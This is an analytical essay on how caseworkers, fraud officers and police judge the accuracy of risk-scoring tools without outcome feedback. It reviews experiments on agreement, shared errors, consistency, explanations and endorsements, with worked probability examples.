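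The formula also requires *a*, and a user who never learns whether the score was right rarely learns whether she was right either. She has one observed rate and two unknowns. In principle a third judge would solve this. The formula can be rewritten as

2 × agreement − 1 = (2*a* − 1)(2*b* − 1)

and a colleague with accuracy *c* adds two more equations of the same form, one for each new pair. If the three pairs agree in 62%, 65% and 60% of files, and everyone does better than a coin toss, the only solution is that the officer is right 80% of the time, the tool 70% and the colleague 75%. But this works only if all three make independent mistakes, and a colleague who trained in the same office and read the same file is a poor candidate for that.

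### How the inference fails

Suppose an officer is right 60% of the time but believes she is right 90% of the time. Her office buys a tool that is 90% accurate. She and the tool agree in 0.6 × 0.9 + 0.4 × 0.1 = 58% of files. She puts 90% into the formula as her own accuracy and gets (0.58 + 0.90 − 1) / 0.80 = 60% for the tool. She has swapped the two accuracies, but because the formula is symmetrical, the agreement rate is the same either way, and seeing more files would not reveal her mistake. Einhorn and Hogarth's account of one-sided experience makes such overconfidence quite plausible.

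Shared errors do the opposite damage. If a tool makes all the same mistakes as the officer, the two agree in every file and the tool looks perfect, although it is no better than she is. To see the cases in between, let *q* be the probability that the tool is wrong on a file that she has got wrong. Then

agreement = *a* + *b* − 1 + 2(1 − *a*)*q*

Suppose a user and the tool are each right 70% of the time. They agree in 40% of files if the tool is never wrong where she is wrong, in 58% if their errors are independent, and in 100% if the tool is always wrong where she is. The tool's accuracy is the same in all three cases, but its potential usefulness falls as agreement rises. At 40% agreement, the tool is right on every file she misjudges, so it could in principle correct all of her errors, while at 100% it could not correct any.

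Very high agreement can be a sign that an officer and a tool share errors, though I suspect few people would see it that way. If their errors are independent, an officer who is better than chance cannot agree with the tool more often than she is right, because even a perfect tool would agree with her only when she was right. So if she thinks she is right in 80% of files but the tool agrees with her in 95%, either she is better than she thought or the two are making the same mistakes.

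Frontline workers and the tools they use are likely to share errors. An Allegheny screener and the tool both draw on administrative records, so an entry about the wrong person could distort both her judgement and the score. Developers also fit tools to outcomes that officials helped to decide. If an agency has long been too suspicious of a certain kind of family, a tool built on its decisions may overstate the risk those families pose, and so may staff who learned the job there. Screeners also often see the score before they have made up their minds. A high score may make the allegations seem more worrying to a screener, and her agreement with the score is then not evidence that it is accurate, even though it looks like a second opinion.

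When an event is rare, two judges tend to make errors on the same cases even if neither has influenced the other. Suppose that 50 of 1,000 claims are fraudulent, and that the officer and the tool each flag 50 claims at random. They will agree on about 905 claims, nearly all of which both passed as honest. Each will also be right on about 905, because most claims are honest. If the officer knew her own accuracy was 90.5% and entered it into the formula with the 90.5% agreement rate, she would conclude that the tool was 100% accurate. The formula fails because both judges miss almost all of the 50 frauds, so they make many of their errors on the same files.

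The 50 files that she flagged would be more informative. On average, the tool also flagged only two or three of them, which is what chance would produce. Cohen's kappa, which discounts the agreement expected by chance, would be about zero. Shared verdicts of "low risk" are therefore weak evidence of accuracy when the event is rare, although they make up most of the agreement that a user experiences.

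### Weighting agreement by confidence

Pescetelli and Yeung propose that people who lack feedback consider how sure they are of their own judgement when they learn from whether an adviser agrees with them. If a screener is 95% sure of her view and the tool disagrees, she should think there is only a 5% chance that the tool is right. If she is 55% sure, that chance is 45%, and the disagreement should count much less against the tool.

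Suppose a frontline user is sure in half of her cases and right in 95% of those. In the other half she is unsure and right in 55%, so her overall accuracy is 75%. A tool is right in 90% of both kinds of case. It agrees with her in 86% of the sure cases and 54% of the unsure ones, or 70% overall. She would think the tool slightly less accurate than herself if she counted agreements across all her cases. If she looked only at the sure cases, she would see 86% agreement and correctly conclude that the tool was more accurate than she is overall. She learns very little from the unsure cases because she is close to guessing in them.

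A user may judge a tool by whether its scores match her own judgement in cases she feels sure about. This method depends on her confidence being a good guide to her accuracy, and Kahneman and Klein give reasons to doubt that it is. It also tests the tool on the cases where she least needs help, so she would not find out if it handled obvious files well and puzzling ones badly.

Pescetelli and Yeung tested their proposal with a visual task. Participants saw two boxes of dots for 160 milliseconds and judged which box contained more dots. The program adjusted the difficulty so that each person was right about 70% of the time. Participants gave an answer and a confidence rating, heard the opinion of a virtual adviser (a photograph with a recorded voice), and then gave a final answer. Half of the participants learned after each trial whether their final answer was correct. The researchers measured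 trust with questionnaires, and influence by how much participants' confidence changed after the advice.

The 46 participants in the first experiment met four advisers, whose errors were independent of the participants' own. Two advisers were right 80% of the time and two 60%. In each pair, one adviser was always right when she sounded sure, while the other's confidence was unrelated to her accuracy. The more accurate advisers and those whose confidence was informative influenced participants more, even in the group that received no feedback. That group's trust ratings showed the same pattern, but it was not statistically significant. There was no reliable difference between the groups, though 23 people in each may have been too few to detect a moderate one.

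So people can learn who is reliable without feedback, at least in favourable conditions. The conditions here were very favourable. Each participant completed 500 trials, more than a caseworker could do in an afternoon, and saw their own percentage of correct final answers at the end of each block, which gave them some idea of *a*.

In the second experiment, with another 46 people, the advisers' errors were no longer independent of the participants' errors. The researchers set each adviser's accuracy and rate of agreement separately, at about 80% or 60%, by controlling how often the adviser agreed when the participant was right and when the participant was wrong. The important comparison is between an adviser who was accurate but often disagreed and one who was inaccurate but usually agreed. Participants were typically wrong in three trials out of ten. Of those three, the accurate adviser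 agreed with the participant's mistake in 0.5 on average, and the agreeable adviser in 2.5. The agreeable adviser agreed slightly more often when the participant was wrong than when the participant was right, so an ideal listener would have become less confident when she agreed.

Participants who got feedback gave higher trust ratings to the more accurate advisers, while participants without feedback gave higher ratings to those who agreed with them more often. Accuracy had no detectable effect on the second group's ratings. It did affect how far they moved their answers, though less than agreement did. They may have picked up something about accuracy through their own confidence, since people tend to be less sure when they are wrong. Agreement also raised trust among participants who got feedback, even though feedback should have made it redundant. Pescetelli and Yeung suggest that this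 was confirmation bias, the tendency to give more weight to evidence that supports what one already thinks.

In the third experiment, all three advisers were about 70% accurate and agreed with participants 58% of the time, differing only in when they agreed. When participants were right, a "bias-sharing" adviser agreed with them in 80% of the trials where they were confident and 60% of those where they were unsure. An "anti-bias" adviser did the reverse, and a third agreed in 70% of both. The 23 participants without feedback trusted the bias-sharing adviser most and were most influenced by it. The 25 with feedback most trusted the anti-bias adviser, who supported them more often when they needed it.

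This is fairly good evidence that confidence matters, because counting agreements alone could not have distinguished the three advisers. But the results don't fit the theory perfectly. Without feedback, the bias-sharing adviser's lead was statistically reliable only over the adviser with constant agreement, and the anti-bias adviser came second, although the theory ranks that adviser last.

Pescetelli and Yeung also simulated many people judging one another in this way, using two groups of agents with equal average accuracy but opposite leanings on ambiguous cases. Agents trusted both groups about equally when feedback was common, but came to trust their own group more when feedback was rare and the evidence was weak. Screeners who share a leaning might likewise find a tool with the same leaning especially convincing, although the simulation did not include such a tool.

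### Sources that match prior beliefs

*Media Bias and Reputation* (Gentzkow and Shapiro, 2006) reaches a similar result with an economic model. In the model, a consumer who is unsure how good a news source is updates her opinion of it by the rules of probability, so she thinks better of the source when its reports fit what she already expected.

A user can reasonably treat a score that matches her own judgement as evidence that the tool is accurate. Suppose a supervisor thinks a new risk-scoring tool is equally likely to be good (right 90% of the time) or worthless (a coin toss), and she is 80% confident that a certain child is safe. A good tool would give this child a low score with probability 0.8 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.1 = 74%, compared with 50% for a worthless one. If the score is low, her belief that the tool is good should rise from 50% to 60%. If it is high, her belief should fall to 34%.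 A colleague who was equally confident that the child was in danger should draw the opposite conclusion from the same score, and both would be reasoning correctly.

In Gentzkow and Shapiro's model, firms slant their reports towards their customers' beliefs because this builds a reputation for quality. They can do this even when it leaves everyone in the market worse off, including themselves. Vendors of risk scores might have a similar incentive. An agency is more likely to renew a contract if its staff find the scores sensible, and a vendor could make the scores look sensible by bringing them closer to what staff already think. I know of no evidence that vendors do this deliberately. But even if they do not, the tools that remain in use will tend to agree with staff if agencies keep the tools that staff like and drop the others.

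The model also predicts less slant when consumers receive independent evidence about the truth, which most frontline users of risk scores lack.

### Experiments with prediction tools

People might treat a statistical model differently from a human adviser. *Human Reliance on Machine Learning Models When Performance Feedback is Limited* (Lu and Yin, 2021) tested this in three experiments with crowd workers. Participants read profiles from real speed-dating events and predicted whether one person would want to see the other again. They then saw a model's prediction and answered again.

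The 301 participants in the first experiment began with 20 profiles on which, according to a pilot study, most people were confident and gave the same answer. That majority answer was correct for 14 profiles and wrong for six. The researchers assigned each participant to one of three models, all with an accuracy of 70%, which differed in how often they matched the majority:

| Agreement with the majority | Correct where the majority was right (of 14) | Correct where the majority was wrong (of 6) | Accuracy |
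|---|---|---|---|
| 40% | 8 | 6 | 70% |
| 70% | 11 | 3 | 70% |
| 100% | 14 | 0 | 70% |

This is the earlier example of an officer and a tool that are each right 70% of the time, with different amounts of overlap between their errors. The model that agreed with the majority on 40% of profiles was correct on every profile that fooled most people, and the model that agreed on 100% made the same mistakes as the majority. Individuals did not always answer with the majority, so their own agreement with the three models averaged 45%, 67% and 90%.

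Everyone then worked through ten harder profiles, on which all three models made identical predictions, so any difference in reliance had to come from the earlier agreement. People whose model had agreed with them the most followed it more than those whose model had agreed with them the least. The gap was 0.34 standard deviations in the share of final answers that matched the model, and 0.49 in the share of initial disagreements in which people switched. The middle group did not differ reliably from either.

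Participants relied more on the agreeable model, both when it was right and when it was wrong, so the extra reliance did not come from skill at spotting good predictions. They also rated it as more accurate, competent, reliable and understandable. They had formed an impression of each model on cases where they were confident, then applied it to cases where they were not. Their impression of the agreeable model rested partly on mistakes that they and the model had both made.

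Lu and Yin then repeated the experiment with 466 new participants and told them, between the two stages, that the model had been right on either 50% or 80% of the first 20 profiles. Reliance now depended on this figure, and earlier agreement had no significant overall effect. Among participants told 80%, those who had agreed with the model more often relied on it somewhat less, though this difference could easily be chance. Lu and Yin suggest that people who had often disagreed with an accurate model began to doubt themselves.

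The formula supports their explanation. Once a user knows the model's accuracy, *b*, the agreement rate becomes evidence about the user's own accuracy, *a*. If errors are independent, someone who agrees with an 80% accurate model half the time is right only half the time, while someone who agrees with it 80% of the time is always right. The first person has much more reason to defer to the model. If the model is known to be 50% accurate, the agreement rate is no evidence of the user's accuracy, and in that condition it made little difference to reliance. So one accuracy figure was enough to displace agreement as evidence of the model's accuracy. But that figure was unusually relevant, since it described the cases participants had just judged.

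The third experiment, with 402 people, varied how sure participants felt about the profiles on which they agreed with the model and those on which they disagreed. Every model was right on 10 of 12 profiles and matched the majority on 8. Disagreement on profiles people felt sure about lowered reliance among those who had also felt sure when they agreed with the model, but made no detectable difference among those who had agreed with it mainly on profiles they were unsure about. Lu and Yin had expected confident agreement to raise reliance and confident disagreement to lower it, each regardless of the other.

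This result is worrying for new or less confident staff, because users who doubt their own competence may ignore a disagreement with the model that should alarm them. But it is the weakest evidence of the three. Participants in different conditions judged different profiles, and to make the conditions comparable, the researchers excluded the roughly one quarter of participants who had agreed with the model most often. Excluding people based on how they behaved during the experiment can itself create differences between the groups.

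### When agreement raises confidence but not reliance

In *Homophily and Incentive Effects in Use of Algorithms* (2022), Fogliato, Fazelpour and colleagues used a task much closer to frontline work and got a different result. ("Homophily" is the tendency to favour people who resemble oneself.) 493 crowd workers read descriptions of defendants sentenced in Pennsylvania and predicted whether each would be rearrested within three years. After giving a first answer, they saw a model's estimated probability of rearrest and its yes-or-no prediction, and could revise their answer.

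Five of the first 15 cases were easy and ten were hard. The researchers had built two models, each about 66% accurate, that gave opposite predictions on the hard cases. By choosing which prediction to show, they could make the tool agree with a participant on nine, five or one of the ten. Only some participants learned the true outcome after each case. Everyone then judged 15 more cases with help from a single model and without feedback.

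Earlier agreement hardly affected how much people used the tool. Among people who received no feedback, those who had agreed with the tool five times switched to its answer about nine percentage points more often than those who had agreed once, but the difference was statistically uncertain. The evidence for it was stronger when the researchers looked only at difficult cases. People who had agreed nine times relied on the tool no more than those who had agreed five times. Fogliato and colleagues speculate that people who almost always agreed with the tool found it redundant, while those who almost never did thought it prone to error.

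Agreement did raise participants' confidence in their own predictions, but only when they received no feedback. Going from one agreement to five raised it by 0.38 on a five-point scale, and going from five to nine added another 0.17, though this second increase was less certain. The added confidence had little basis, because participants were right on only 45% of the hard cases, slightly worse than a coin toss.

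Using agreement as evidence of a tool's accuracy is circular. The more a screener trusts her own judgement, the more she takes a matching score as evidence that the tool is accurate. If the match also makes her more confident in her judgement, she will give the next match more weight, even if she and the tool have both been wrong every time.

The amount of agreement is unlikely to explain why agreement raised reliance in Lu and Yin's first experiment but scarcely did so here. The reported averages suggest that participants agreed with the tool on a little over four of the five easy cases. If so, their total agreement over the first 15 cases was roughly 35%, 60% or 90%, a range at least as wide as Lu and Yin's.

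The disagreements fell on different kinds of cases in the two studies. Lu and Yin's participants disagreed with the model on cases where most people feel sure of the answer. Fogliato and colleagues put the disagreements on hard cases, so that nobody would dismiss the tool for an obvious mistake. By the formula, someone who is right 45% of the time learns almost nothing about a tool from agreeing with it. Confidence-weighting would also predict a smaller effect on hard cases, but it can't fully explain the difference, because participants felt only slightly less sure on those cases than on easy ones (3.5 against 3.9 out of five).

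Fogliato and colleagues also told participants that the tool's forecasts were well calibrated and explained what this meant. Lu and Yin's second experiment suggests that information about a tool's performance can replace agreement as the basis for judging its accuracy. Seeing the probability also helps people discount a weak prediction, since a 52% chance of rearrest barely conflicts with a person's prediction of no rearrest.

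Finally, the conflict may be smaller than it looks. The study had about 80 people for each combination of agreement and feedback, so it would have missed an effect of 0.34 standard deviations roughly 40% of the time. Fogliato and colleagues also suggest that similarity may matter less with algorithms than with people, but a modest effect that depends on the user's confidence fits both sets of results.

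### Police officers and a single recommendation

Crowd workers have no professional judgement to defend in such tasks. For *‘Just like I thought’*, Selten, Robeer and Grimmelikhuijsen recruited 124 Dutch police officers with street-level experience. Each read up to three scenarios (a burglary, a cash-machine robbery and a stabbing) in which the dispatcher wanted help fencing off the area. A mock predictive policing system, modelled on one the Dutch police were developing, forecast the offenders' escape routes and recommended one of two locations. The officer then chose where to go.

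The researchers had interviewed other officers to establish which location would seem right to a professional. After a cash-machine robbery, for example, officers expect the robbers to flee in a fast car by motorway, so only the location near the motorway fitted their judgement. The researchers randomly varied which of the two locations the system recommended and whether it gave a reason. Giving a reason made no significant difference to trust.

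Across 294 completed scenarios, officers trusted a recommendation more when it fitted professional judgement. When the system gave no reason, trust averaged 5.26 on a seven-point scale for advice that fitted and 4.73 for advice that did not. When it gave a reason, the averages were 5.25 and 4.98. Advice that went against professional judgement still scored above the midpoint of four, which suggests a weaker effect than Selten and colleagues' conclusion that officers only trust recommendations that confirm what they already thought.

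The researchers attribute the difference to confirmation bias, but an unbiased officer would also show a difference. Suppose again that she is right 80% of the time and the tool 70%, with independent errors. When they agree, the tool's recommendation is right with probability 0.56 / 0.62, or 90%. When they disagree, it is right with probability 0.14 / 0.38, or 37%. She should therefore trust the recommendation far more when it matches her own judgement. To show bias, the researchers would have to show that officers discounted conflicting advice more than it deserved, which they could not check because the scenarios had no correct answer.

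Officers who trusted the system's advice more were also more likely to go to the recommended location. This is only limited evidence about reliance, because the experiment did not record where they would have gone without the system. The link was also weak. Each extra point of trust was associated with about 28% higher odds of following the advice. A good fit raised trust by about 0.4 of a point on average, which would raise those odds by only about 10%.

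These results are compatible with the crowd-worker experiments because they concern a different inference. Lu and Yin, and Fogliato and colleagues, both asked whether a history of agreement changes how people treat later predictions. Selten and colleagues asked whether people believe a particular recommendation more when it matches their own view. That effect would occur even if people learned nothing about the tool from one case to the next. An officer could discount surprising advice for years without changing her general opinion of the system.

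Selten and colleagues see both a safeguard and a danger in officers doubting advice that surprises them. These officers will catch some of the system's errors, but they will miss errors that match their own and may reject advice that would have corrected them. Which effect is larger depends on who is right more often when officer and tool disagree. In 100 decisions, an officer who is right 80% of the time will disagree with a 70% accurate tool 38 times and be right in 24 of them, so she does better to follow her own judgement. An officer who is right 60% of the time will disagree with a 90% accurate tool 42 times and be right in only six. She would do much better to follow the tool, but her agreement rate of 58% is almost the same as the first officer's 62%.

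## Consistency, plausibility and explanations in the tool's output

Users with no opinion of their own about a case cannot judge the score by whether they agree with it. But over months of use, they see whether similar cases get similar scores, whether the output makes sense, how precise the numbers are and, on some systems, which records were used to produce them. This is all process feedback, because it does not include the outcomes of the cases.

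### Stable scores

If a tool gives two different answers to the same question, at least one of them is wrong. *Evaluating Superhuman Models with Consistency Checks* (2023) builds a method of testing AI systems on this fact, for tasks where nobody knows the right answers. The reasoning even yields a number. Suppose a fraud office runs every claim through a yes-or-no tool twice, with identical records, and the two answers differ for a share *d* of the claims. Each of those pairs contains exactly one wrong answer, so at least *d*/2 of all the answers are wrong, and

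accuracy ≤ 1 − *d*/2

If the answer changes on 20% of claims, the tool can be right at most 90% of the time.

Stable answers are not necessarily accurate. When *d* is zero, the accuracy could be anything from 0 to 100%. For example, a tool that returns "no fraud" for every claim is perfectly stable but detects no fraud. If a programmer reverses the coding of one field, so that the tool counts verified bank accounts as unverified, the same mistake will recur every day, and staff may come to think of it as how the tool works.

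In practice users compare similar cases, which is a weaker test. Two families may look alike to a screener who has not opened the hospital record that distinguishes them. A tool that uses the record to score them differently will seem erratic to her. Stability is also a poor way to tell good tools from bad ones, because almost any computer program returns the same output for the same input.

### Experiments with route planners

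People trust a tool more when they can see a pattern in its output. De Vries and Midden, in *Modeling the antecedents of system trust*, had Dutch students act as dispatchers who sent cars across London by the quickest route. Each student used four route planners that looked identical but supposedly ran on different algorithms. Two consistently favoured arterial roads, and the other two picked at random from a set of alternatives. The students read beforehand that either a majority or a minority of other people endorsed the planner. They could stake credits on each route. They would supposedly lose those credits if the route proved slow and double them if it proved fast.

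The students saw every route on a map, but they did not know London's traffic well enough to judge whether a route was quick. Before they used a planner, their trust followed the endorsement. After they had used a consistent planner, the endorsement no longer made a detectable difference. After a random one, trust had fallen, and it was still higher for planners with majority support. (The paper gives the number of students as 24, though most of its statistical tests imply 32.)

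*Assessing technology in the absence of proof* (De Vries, van den Berg and Midden, 2015) reports three follow-up route-planner experiments, again without outcome feedback. The experiments measured trust by ratings and by the credits people staked. In the first, process feedback altered how strongly endorsements affected trust. In the second, consistent process feedback outweighed the endorsements, while inconsistent process feedback did not. The third varied face validity, or how sensible the process feedback looked. High face validity produced more trust than low, but the effects of consistency and inconsistency largely remained at both levels. A combined analysis of the three experiments confirmed these results.

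The students in the earlier experiment saw no evidence that the consistent planners were faster. A planner that always prefers arterial roads might send every car into the same traffic jam. De Vries and Midden suggest that people assume a recurring pattern has a reason, such as roadworks in the area the route avoids, and that this belief makes them more willing to rely on the advice, even if the real procedure has nothing to do with roadworks.

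This matters most when the endorsement is the better evidence. Colleagues may recommend a tool because they have read an audit of it. A user who gives more weight to a run of consistent outputs is then relying on how orderly the scores look when better evidence of accuracy is available. De Vries and colleagues propose that designers let novices infer how a system works, because this may foster initial trust, but that is good advice for an agency only if the tool deserves the trust.

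### Sensible output and exact numbers

Plausibility is a looser standard than agreement. A dispatcher who has no preferred route from Camden to Greenwich can still see that a route through Heathrow is absurd. Absurd output often comes from a fault in the data or the program, so it makes sense to treat it as a warning. But most errors are less obvious. If a fraud tool flags an honest claimant who has moved house three times, the flag is wrong but looks reasonable. Correct output can also look wrong, as when a detour that seems foolish on the map avoids a closed bridge.

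An exact number can suggest care. A colleague who says "37.5%" rather than "about a third" has probably counted something. A program, however, prints as many digits as its designer allows, even when little evidence supports them. Suppose a tool gives a claim a 37.5% risk of fraud because 75 of 200 earlier claims of the same type were fraudulent. Chance alone leaves the true rate uncertain between roughly 31% and 44%, and that range doesn't allow for any change in fraud since then.

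Allegheny's scale of 1 to 20 is coarser, but it can still imply more precision than the score has. Kawakami, Sivaraman and colleagues (2022), in *Improving Human-AI Partnerships in Child Welfare*, observed and interviewed nine of the county's screeners and four supervisors. One supervisor had run the tool several times on the same referral and seen the score change from 14 to 7 with no apparent change in the inputs. Someone may have updated a record between runs. If not, at least one of the scores was wrong, and the difference could matter because only the 7 is low enough for the county's default dismissal.

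### Mistakes in the records

Sometimes a user can see that a score does not reflect the facts of a case. One Allegheny screener told Kawakami and colleagues about a high score that seemed to come mainly from the records of a child's father. The screener knew that he was in jail and had no contact with the child. The staff found no other sign of immediate danger and overrode the score. They sent another case for investigation despite its low score, because the caller's allegations concerned a relative who was visiting the child and whom the tool had not included.

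A mistake of this kind is good evidence about the score in front of the user. *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (2020) found that Allegheny staff often overrode scores that the system had miscalculated, and noticing such mistakes may help to explain why. They are much weaker evidence about the tool in general. Users notice errors only in facts they happen to know, so they cannot tell how many others they have missed. Many errors also barely change the score. If the developers trained the model on records with the same flaw, its weights may already reflect that some of the fathers listed are absent.

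The tool predicts court-ordered removal, and the father's record might help it do so even though the record is irrelevant to whether the child is in danger. An imprisoned father cannot hurt the child, but he also can't take the child in if the mother is unable to cope. The screener would be right to ignore his record in her own decision, but that wouldn't show that the tool forecasts removals badly.

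### What a list of factors can show

Some tools display the factors behind each score, which seems to let users check how the tool reached it. A common technique called LIME fits a simple linear formula to the model's behaviour on cases close to the one being scored. The user then sees the formula's weights as a list of what pushed the prediction up or down.

A fraud tool might start every claim at 10%, add 20 points for two changes of address and 15 for a missing payslip, and subtract 5 for a long history of honest claims. A claim with all three features scores 40%. The officer can check the addition, but not whether two changes of address deserve 20 points, because that depends on how many earlier claimants with two changes of address turned out to be committing fraud. If the developers had randomly shuffled the outcomes before training the tool, it could still produce a list of points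 for every claim. Each list would accurately describe how the model reached its score, even though the scores would predict fraud no better than chance.

Chen, Liao and colleagues (2023), in *Understanding the Role of Human Intuition on Reliance in Human-AI Decision-Making*, distinguish understanding how a model decides from knowing how the case should be decided. Users need both to find an error, and a factor list helps only with the first. The list can still expose a mistake when the user knows something relevant that the model doesn't take into account. For example, a screener who knew the father was in jail could discount a score on seeing that he accounted for most of it.

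People can also read causes into lists. In Allegheny, past referrals raise a family's score, and on average they may well be a warning sign. But screeners described parents in custody disputes who repeatedly report each other, which raises the score without any change in the child's safety. *Sibyl* (2021) is a set of explanation screens for child welfare workers. Its developers worried that users could take one view as a suggestion about what to do or a picture of real causes, and feedback on the designs confirmed this. Screeners also thought some screens showed too much information to use while making a decision.

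### Retired officers and a patrol map

Mehrotra, van Delden and colleagues (2025), in *Even explanations will not help in trusting [this] fundamentally biased system*, tested whether explanations help people trust a predictive policing tool when they should. They recruited 12 retired Dutch police officers and 180 lay people. In each of eight rounds, participants read investigation notes and chose a hotspot for a police patrol. A mock AI assistant then recommended a hotspot, and participants made a final choice. Depending on the group, the assistant gave no explanation, a text explanation, a graphic one, or both. The explanations covered the contributing factors, a confidence percentage and a similar past case. Participants saw their points only at the end.

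The researchers measured whether people followed correct recommendations and rejected incorrect ones, and whether they recognised when the assistant was more trustworthy than they were and chose accordingly. The researchers also measured the switch fraction and the agreement fraction, which Mehrotra and colleagues count as measures of calibrated trust, although neither depends on whether the assistant was right.

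The type of explanation made no significant difference to any of the four among the lay participants, and the officers' results showed no major differences either. Officers who received text and graphics together reported more trust, averaging 61 on a scale from −100 to 100 against 41 for the others, but they did not make better choices. With only 12 officers across four conditions, one or two unusually trusting officers could account for that gap. The lay participants showed no such difference in trust, though they rated the graphic and the combination as more useful than no explanation. The serving officers studied by Selten and colleagues also trusted a recommendation about as much without a reason as with one.

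The design limits what these results can show about explanations. In real life nobody can establish which hotspot is correct, so the researchers fixed the correct answers in advance. They also classed the assistant as trustworthy in four rounds and untrustworthy in the other four, based on the location data it supposedly had. But the assistant was right in two rounds of each kind, so even an explanation that conveyed its trustworthiness perfectly would not have helped participants pick the right hotspot. The lack of any effect on the second measure is more informative, because that measure concerned trustworthiness. However, the lay sample was only large enough to detect a medium-sized effect.

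Half of the officers wrote in their comments that they had reasoned for themselves before looking at the recommendation. Twelve lay participants said that when an explanation was hard to follow, they went along with the assistant because checking whether it was right was too much trouble.

### How intuition decides what an explanation does

Chen and colleagues asked 26 people, most of them experienced with machine learning, to think aloud while they used a model. Half judged from a profile whether someone earned more than $50,000, and half guessed a person's profession from an online biography. They judged 16 cases without the model's predictions and then again with them. In the second round, they saw a factor list for eight cases and, for the other eight, two similar cases from the model's training data, each with the model's prediction and the true answer. The researchers deliberately included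 many errors, so the model was right on only 10 of the 16 cases.

Combining the two tasks gives the following counts of correct final answers:

| First answer | Model's prediction | Finally correct with a factor list | Finally correct with similar cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right | Wrong | 13 of 31 | 24 of 38 |
| Wrong | Wrong | 3 of 47 | 10 of 40 |
| Wrong | Right | 25 of 35 | 26 of 42 |
| Right | Right | 89 of 95 | 88 of 88 |

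With factor lists, participants were right 62.5% of the time, exactly as often as the model and hardly more often than when they had judged alone. With similar cases, they were right 71% of the time.

In the think-aloud recordings, people overrode predictions for three reasons. Some had a strong intuition about the answer, like the participant who ignored the model because truck drivers in private haulage earn good money. Others disagreed with the weight the explanation gave a feature, and still others noticed a sign that the prediction was unreliable. Those with none of these reasons usually went along with the model.

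On 18 occasions, someone with a factor list gave up a correct answer for a wrong prediction. In eight of these, the person admitted to having little intuition about the case and deferred. In six they agreed with the list, and in four they disagreed with it but followed the prediction anyway. The lists also made it harder to form an intuition. Two participants said that the coloured highlights in the biographies led them to scan the marked words or to think less. Occasionally someone made the opposite mistake and rejected a correct prediction because the exact weight of one feature looked wrong.

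The study did not test predictions without explanations, so it cannot show how much of the over-reliance came from the factor lists and how much from the predictions themselves. Chen and colleagues cite several earlier experiments that made this comparison and found that factor lists increased over-reliance. Their own comparison between lists and similar cases is more direct, but they treat the figures as exploratory because the study had 26 participants.

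The similar cases probably helped because they included true outcomes, which gave participants a small sample of the model's record on cases like the one they were judging. On 23 occasions, the model had been wrong about both similar cases. It was also wrong about the new case every time, and participants gave the right answer in 20 of the 23. A child welfare agency could also show screeners similar past cases, but its recorded outcomes for dismissed reports are incomplete.

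The factor lists also contained a less visible sign that the model might be wrong. When the factors for and against nearly cancelled out, the model was wrong in 41 of 64 views, compared with 37 of 144 for the more lopsided lists. A near-tie usually means that the model could easily have made the opposite prediction. In the terms of Schlicker and colleagues, this cue was relevant and available, but few participants detected it. Stating the probability as a number might have helped them more than charting the factors behind it.

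### How Allegheny screeners worked out the score

Allegheny's screeners had neither lists nor examples. The county publishes documentation about its model but deliberately tells staff very little, because it fears they would adjust the inputs to get the score they wanted. Most of the people Kawakami and colleagues interviewed knew little about how the tool worked, even after years of using it. Few could recall anyone telling them which factors it used, and one asked the interviewer what they were.

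So they worked it out for themselves. They looked through a family's history, guessed the score and then ran the tool, sometimes as a game among colleagues. They talked over puzzling scores across the open-plan office. Some ran a referral without one relative, then with that person included, and compared the results. One screener told the researchers that the allegations had no effect on the score, but then re-ran an old truancy referral with new allegations of neglect and substance abuse by a caregiver and saw the score go up.

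Kawakami and colleagues compared the most common theories with the model's published weights:

| What screeners thought raised the score | What the weights show |
|---|---|
| Many earlier referrals | Past referrals did raise it |
| Contact with public services and the courts | Substance-abuse and juvenile-probation records raised it, records of neurotic disorders lowered it slightly, and the county had dropped welfare records in 2018 |
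| More people on the report | More parents, victims and alleged perpetrators raised it, but more children lowered it |
| Younger alleged victims | Infants and preschool children did count for more than teenagers |

This is a respectable result for people working without documentation, and their guesses about individual scores were often accurate too. Their errors are the kind to expect from casual observation. Large families often have many adults as well as many children, so a screener who sees high scores for long reports cannot easily separate the two effects. The theory about services partly described an earlier version of the model, since at least one supervisor still thought that public assistance drove the score. Screeners could learn little from their methods about how large each effect was.

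These theories changed how people used the tool. Screeners discounted high scores that they attributed to a long string of referrals. One participant believed that the type of allegation mattered and was wary of entering too many allegations when this might raise the score unfairly. The county had kept the model's details from its staff in the hope of preventing this behaviour. Unexplained changes in the score led some screeners to think the tool was hypersensitive or unreliable, much as random routes had lowered the students' trust. Several said they could use the score better if they knew more about how the tool calculated it.

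### What probing can establish

A screener can learn how the tool scores different versions of a family's records by re-running it as many times as she likes. But the tool's accuracy depends on how its scores relate to what later happens to families, and she can't learn that from re-running it. Even if she could predict every score perfectly, she still wouldn't know how many high-scoring families went on to lose a child.

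Probing the tool can expose an error only if the screener knows how two scores should be related. Some rules are indisputable, such as that the order in which she enters household members should not change the score. A single violation proves that something is wrong, but a tool could pass every such test and still predict poorly.

Most of the rules that screeners apply are less reliable. For example, a screener who adds a child to a report and sees the score fall might conclude that the tool is broken, because another child means another person at risk. But the model also counts alleged victims. If that count stays the same, nobody has reported the extra child as harmed, and the lower score may be correct. Only the outcomes of many such families could show whether the tool or the screener is wrong.

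Leaving a relative out of the calculation is more useful when the screener knows something about that person. If the score drops from 19 to 9 without the jailed father, she learns that most of it came from someone who plays no part in the child's life, and she can give the score less weight. She still does not know whether 9 is the right score, or how far to trust the next 19.

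## What employers, rules and colleagues signal about a tool

A screener who can't test a tool might reasonably suppose that her employer has. The agency has analysts, a budget and the records of thousands of past cases, and it chose the tool. The students in De Vries and Midden's study relied on other people's endorsements of a route planner until they had watched it work. A frontline user has more reason than those students to rely on an endorsement, because her employer may have seen outcomes that she never will.

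### What an employer's choice can show

Her reasoning might run as follows: the agency tested the tool, it would not have deployed a bad one, so the tool is probably good. How far this supports the conclusion depends on how often the agency would deploy a bad tool. Suppose that half of the tools on the market are good, and that the agency would deploy 90% of the good ones it considered. If it would deploy only 10% of the bad ones, a tool in use has a 90% chance of being good (0.45 out of 0.50). If it would deploy 80% of the bad ones, perhaps because they are cheap, the chance is 53%, and the screener has learned almost nothing from her employer's decision. In general, the decision multiplies the odds that the tool is good by

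P(deployed | good) / P(deployed | bad)

which is 9 for the first agency and about 1.1 for the second. Staff see the tools that their agency bought and not the ones it turned down, so they can't easily tell which kind of agency they work for.

Further praise may add less than it seems to. Suppose a director, a trainer and a colleague all recommend the tool to a screener, and each would be twice as likely to recommend a good tool as a bad one. If they formed their opinions independently, the chance that the tool is good rises from 50% to 89%. If the trainer and the colleague are repeating the director, it rises only to 67%, because the screener has heard just one independent opinion.

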